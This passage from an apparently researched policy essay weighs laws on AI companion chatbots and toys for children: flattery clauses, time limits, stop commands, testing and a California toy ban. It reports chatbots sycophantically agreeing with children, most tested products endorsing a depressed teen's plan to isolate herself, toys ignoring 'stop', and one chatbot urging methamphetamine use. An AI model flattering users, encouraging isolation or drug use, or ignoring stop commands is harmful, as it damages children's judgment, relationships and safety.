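| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting age in force since February 2025 | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| EU toy safety regulation | Adopted in 2025; applies from August 2030 | Mental health in general |
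| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Dependence and the replacement of social interaction |
| Australia's industry codes | In force since March 2026 | None |

### Banning flattery without banning agreement

Adam's Law comes closest to dealing with bad advice, but legislators changed the relevant clause before they passed it. The June 2026 version defined "sycophantic" replies as ones that validate a user's preferences or desires in order to keep the user engaged. It would have barred such replies when they were likely to impair the user's ability to make their own choices. The final law instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

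The difference between the June wording and the final rule matters for the girl whose friend didn't save her a seat. The final rule would probably bar a chatbot from calling her the kindest person in her school, but it would probably let the chatbot calmly agree that her friend was mean. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approving replies made adults about as reluctant to apologise whether the replies sounded machine-like or warm. The June wording therefore fits the evidence better. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had cited those experiments in its analysis.

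However, the June wording would have been hard to enforce. A prosecutor would have had to show that a reply was meant to keep the child engaged or had that effect, and also that it was likely to impair her choices. A clumsy rule against validation could also make companies afraid to support a bullied child who is in the right.

Testing chatbots would be easier than defining the perfect reply. A regulator could give each product the same few hundred one-sided accounts of children's quarrels, count how often it takes the child's side, and compare the results with how parents and teachers respond to the same accounts. Adam's Law requires companies to assess the risk of certain harms before they release a chatbot, but psychological harm counts only if it is severe, and a month-long falling-out with a friend usually wouldn't qualify. Prosecutors can seek penalties for excessive flattery without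 showing severe harm, but a family that sues over emotional harm has to show serious distress.

Two other clauses in the law are more useful here. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming that a special relationship lets it understand a child, which would cover Pilyoung Kim's example of a system that says it understands a child better than their brother does. They must also stop it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office, describes the law as covering manipulative replies that promote isolation from friends and family, but the final text has no clause about friends. The nearest clause concerns chatbots that discourage a child from taking health or safety worries to a suitable adult.

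That omission could matter. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten chatbot products and proposed some terrible ideas. Children and Screens reports that nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, and four supported dropping out of high school. The test was small, with only ten products and one invented teenager, but the replies about staying in her bedroom combine bad advice with displacement, because they support the girl's plan to stop seeing people.

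SB 243, Adam's Law and the GUARD Act all require some form of notice that a chatbot is an AI. This may help a young child who isn't sure what she is talking to, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce the effects of a chatbot's agreement, since even an explicit warning about flattery didn't reduce them in adults.

### Two hours a day

Adam's Law has clearer rules about time. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day with one company's companion chatbots. The company must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the default time limits as unique.

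The limits will probably affect few children, because the 9- to 12-year-olds in the October survey who had used AI the day before spent about an hour on it. This may be the right result, since heavy users stand to lose the most time with friends. But a child can get around the daily limit by using another company's chatbot. The law also doesn't distinguish between an hour of use that replaces television and an hour that replaces football with the neighbours.

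No experiment supports a two-hour limit over a limit of one or three hours. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, the agreeing AI didn't measurably reduce the time adults spent with other people. A time limit is still a sensible precaution because most children lose little by it. Turning off notifications is even easier to defend, since they can interrupt the time with friends that parents want to protect.

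The psychologist Anne Maheux suggests in the Children and Screens guidance that children might become less attached to companions that don't remember everything. But a companion with its memory turned off can't hold a child to a promise made yesterday to let the companion choose the game. Parents who want their child to practise keeping agreements with a companion would have to turn its memory back on, which might also increase the child's attachment.

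### Obedience, feelings and the off switch

None of these rules requires a companion to refuse ordinary commands. That seems right, because there is little evidence that giving orders to machines makes children bossier with people. A law requiring companions to refuse such commands would annoy many families for an uncertain benefit.

There is a much better case for requiring a companion to obey the command to stop. The toys in the Washington study often failed to do this. Adam's Law forbids chatbots to discourage children from taking breaks, but a toy that doesn't understand "go to bed" isn't discouraging them from doing so. A safety standard could require a toy to go quiet in response to the phrases children actually use. Testing a toy with a few children for an hour or two would be enough to find the worst failures.

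The laws also limit how a companion may refuse. Under Adam's Law, a companion used by children must not claim to be conscious or capable of emotion. The Oregon Legislature has passed a bill that requires reasonable steps to prevent a companion from pretending to depend emotionally on a minor. A chatbot covered by these rules couldn't use Robovie's lines about hurt feelings and fear of the dark, but it could still object that it hadn't finished its turn.

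This rule is a reasonable way out of Kahn's dilemma. The Chicago pupils learned at least as well from robots that said they had no feelings, so the rule doesn't have to prevent useful teaching. It also protects teenagers like the one whose chatbot seemed hurt, which made them feel guilty about pursuing a classmate.

### Testing toys before sale

In March 2026, the Cambridge researchers who watched young children play with Gabbo recommended limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend them or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, and tighter control over other companies' access to AI models. They also urged manufacturers to test their toys with children and consult specialists in child protection before selling the toys.

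Limits on friendship are a response to the affection that some children showed Gabbo. Goodacre worries that a child may tell the toy about feelings instead of telling an adult, and get a poor answer. But the researchers accept that the children may have been using their imaginations. Children have loved stuffed rabbits for generations, so a sensible rule would restrict what the toy says rather than how the child feels about it, for example by stopping the toy from calling itself the child's best friend or asking for secrets.

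Testing with children would have caught many of Gabbo's faults, including its reply to the imaginary present. But a few play sessions can't show whether a toy affects how children share or argue. Finding that out would take a much larger trial lasting months. Regulators could require the short tests now and ask companies with large sales to help pay for the longer trials.

Adam's Law requires companies to test their chatbots with children and parents every two years, starting by 2028, but only to check that people can find and use the safety controls. These tests don't show whether the controls protect anyone. Saha and colleagues found the same weakness in academic evaluations, and they cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI.

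The Cambridge report also recommends labels that help families judge whether a toy is suitable. Nearly half of the early-years staff in its survey didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance, according to the University of Cambridge. A label helps a parent decide whether to buy a toy, whereas the warning banner tested with adults was supposed to change how they reacted during a conversation, so its failure is only weak evidence against labels. A useful label might state whether the toy stops when told, whether it remembers conversations and whether it works with two children playing at once.

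### What families and schools can do

Medical and children's organisations are mostly wary of AI companions. Common Sense Media shares the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's concern about safety and recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the ban on toys, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory on adolescents called for healthy boundaries around simulated relationships. These positions are based largely on concern about companions giving dangerous advice and on general knowledge of child development. Maheux acknowledges that there is very little research on parenting around AI, so the more detailed advice is expert opinion.

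The most promising family practice is for parents and children to use a companion together, because a parent can offer another point of view when the companion simply agrees. The University of Cambridge recommends keeping AI toys in shared rooms, playing with the child and talking about what the toy says. If a toy agrees with a girl that her brother is horrible, her father can ask what her brother would say happened. He may also know that she hit her brother first. The mothers in the mediation trials asked similar questions, but no trial has tested such questions in conversations about an AI.

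Siblings could also share one toy instead of getting one each. They would then have to agree on who talks to it next, as the pairs in the Keepon study had to settle who got the only ice-cream cone. A parent may need to help, since Gabbo worked poorly with more than two people and an older sibling can easily take over.

Watching a teenager's chats is harder. Saha and colleagues describe research arguing that restrictive controls undermine young people's autonomy and trust. Clark recommends that parents ask what their teenager uses AI for and let the teenager do most of the talking. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media compares parental controls to Whack-a-Mole because new apps keep appearing. This is a good argument for default limits like California's, which apply even if a parent does nothing.

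Experts in the Children and Screens guidance suggest keeping meals and bedrooms free of screens. Clark adds that parents have to "fill the vacuum" with something compelling. If a boy with nobody to play with loses his talking bear, he may just watch more television, but if he spends the time with a friend next door, he has a playmate who can say no.

Protected time with other children is therefore easier to recommend than any particular limit on AI, and it remains worthwhile even if the worries about companions prove wrong. Maheux warns against scheduling so many activities that children have no time for friends, and Clark thinks they need some play without adults watching. Parents can stay out of minor arguments, but the aim isn't more quarrelling, so they can help when the children are stuck and let them choose the solution.

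Schools can protect this time through breaks and unstructured play. Lessons in settling disputes may improve children's skills, although they did little to reduce young children's misbehaviour. In class, teachers could have groups discuss a question before anyone asks an AI. These discussions differ from disputes over toys, but they still require children to give each other reasons. In classroom research reviewed by Saha and colleagues, rapid prompts from an AI interrupted children's discussions, and the work often fell to one child in the group.

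### Acting before the evidence arrives

The arguments for California's toy ban concern other dangers. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Padilla's office, lists sexual conversations, advice on where to find knives and matches, addictive features and poor privacy. The committee's analysis discusses sycophancy, but its example is a chatbot that urges a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. None of this shows that the toys damage children's ability to negotiate.

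Legislators could still reasonably act before anyone has measured that effect. Children Now (2026), which sponsored the ban, argues that a single flaw could reach millions of children at once, and that updates can change a toy after a family has bought it. Because of such updates, a study of a toy in 2027 may not apply to the version on sale in 2029. Companies can start selling the toys again when the ban ends in 2031, but if the toys turn out to be harmful, a child can't repeat the four years between ages four and eight that she would have spent with them without the ban.

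Most preschoolers seem to lose little by waiting, since Gabbo was a poor playmate and the hoped-for benefits for language remain unproven. But the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the ban only postpones deciding how to regulate these products. It also warns that an earlier version, which covered toys for anyone under 18, could include tutoring tools. The final law covers only physical products for under-16s and exempts voice assistants that don't form a relationship with the user, but it could still apply to an educational robot.

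The complaint about postponement is strong because the law doesn't commission any research. Comparing California with places where the toys remain on sale could require a very large sample. Suppose that 5% of children elsewhere own one of the toys, and that it makes those children worse at negotiating by half a standard deviation. The average for all children there would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. By the same formula as before, researchers would need about 25,000 children in each place to detect the difference. The ban would do more good if legislators used the four years to pay for trials in places where families can still buy the toys.

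The evidence on lost social practice is too weak to support banning companions for teenagers. Most teenagers still prefer their friends, and the experiments on apologising tested adults. The danger of self-harm might still justify a ban. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms to bans that cut young people off from useful tools. Civil liberties groups think the GUARD Act's wording is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that another federal bill would impose one style of parenting on everyone.

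The decision is harder when a teenager is isolated. Isolated teenagers, like the boy who rehearsed with a chatbot before telling his crush how he felt, have the most to gain from a patient partner, but they may also have the most to lose. Clark says the young patients he sees with poor social skills often "fall into a pit" with AI and struggle to use what they've practised when they're with other people. Those are a psychiatrist's impressions of patients who came for help, so they can't show how often practice goes well.

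A ban on companions could still allow some practice of this kind. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. A single session with an invented character, like the one in which Israeli children argued with Sagi about his party, would probably fall outside that definition. A school counsellor could run such a session with a shy pupil and then help him try the same thing with a classmate.
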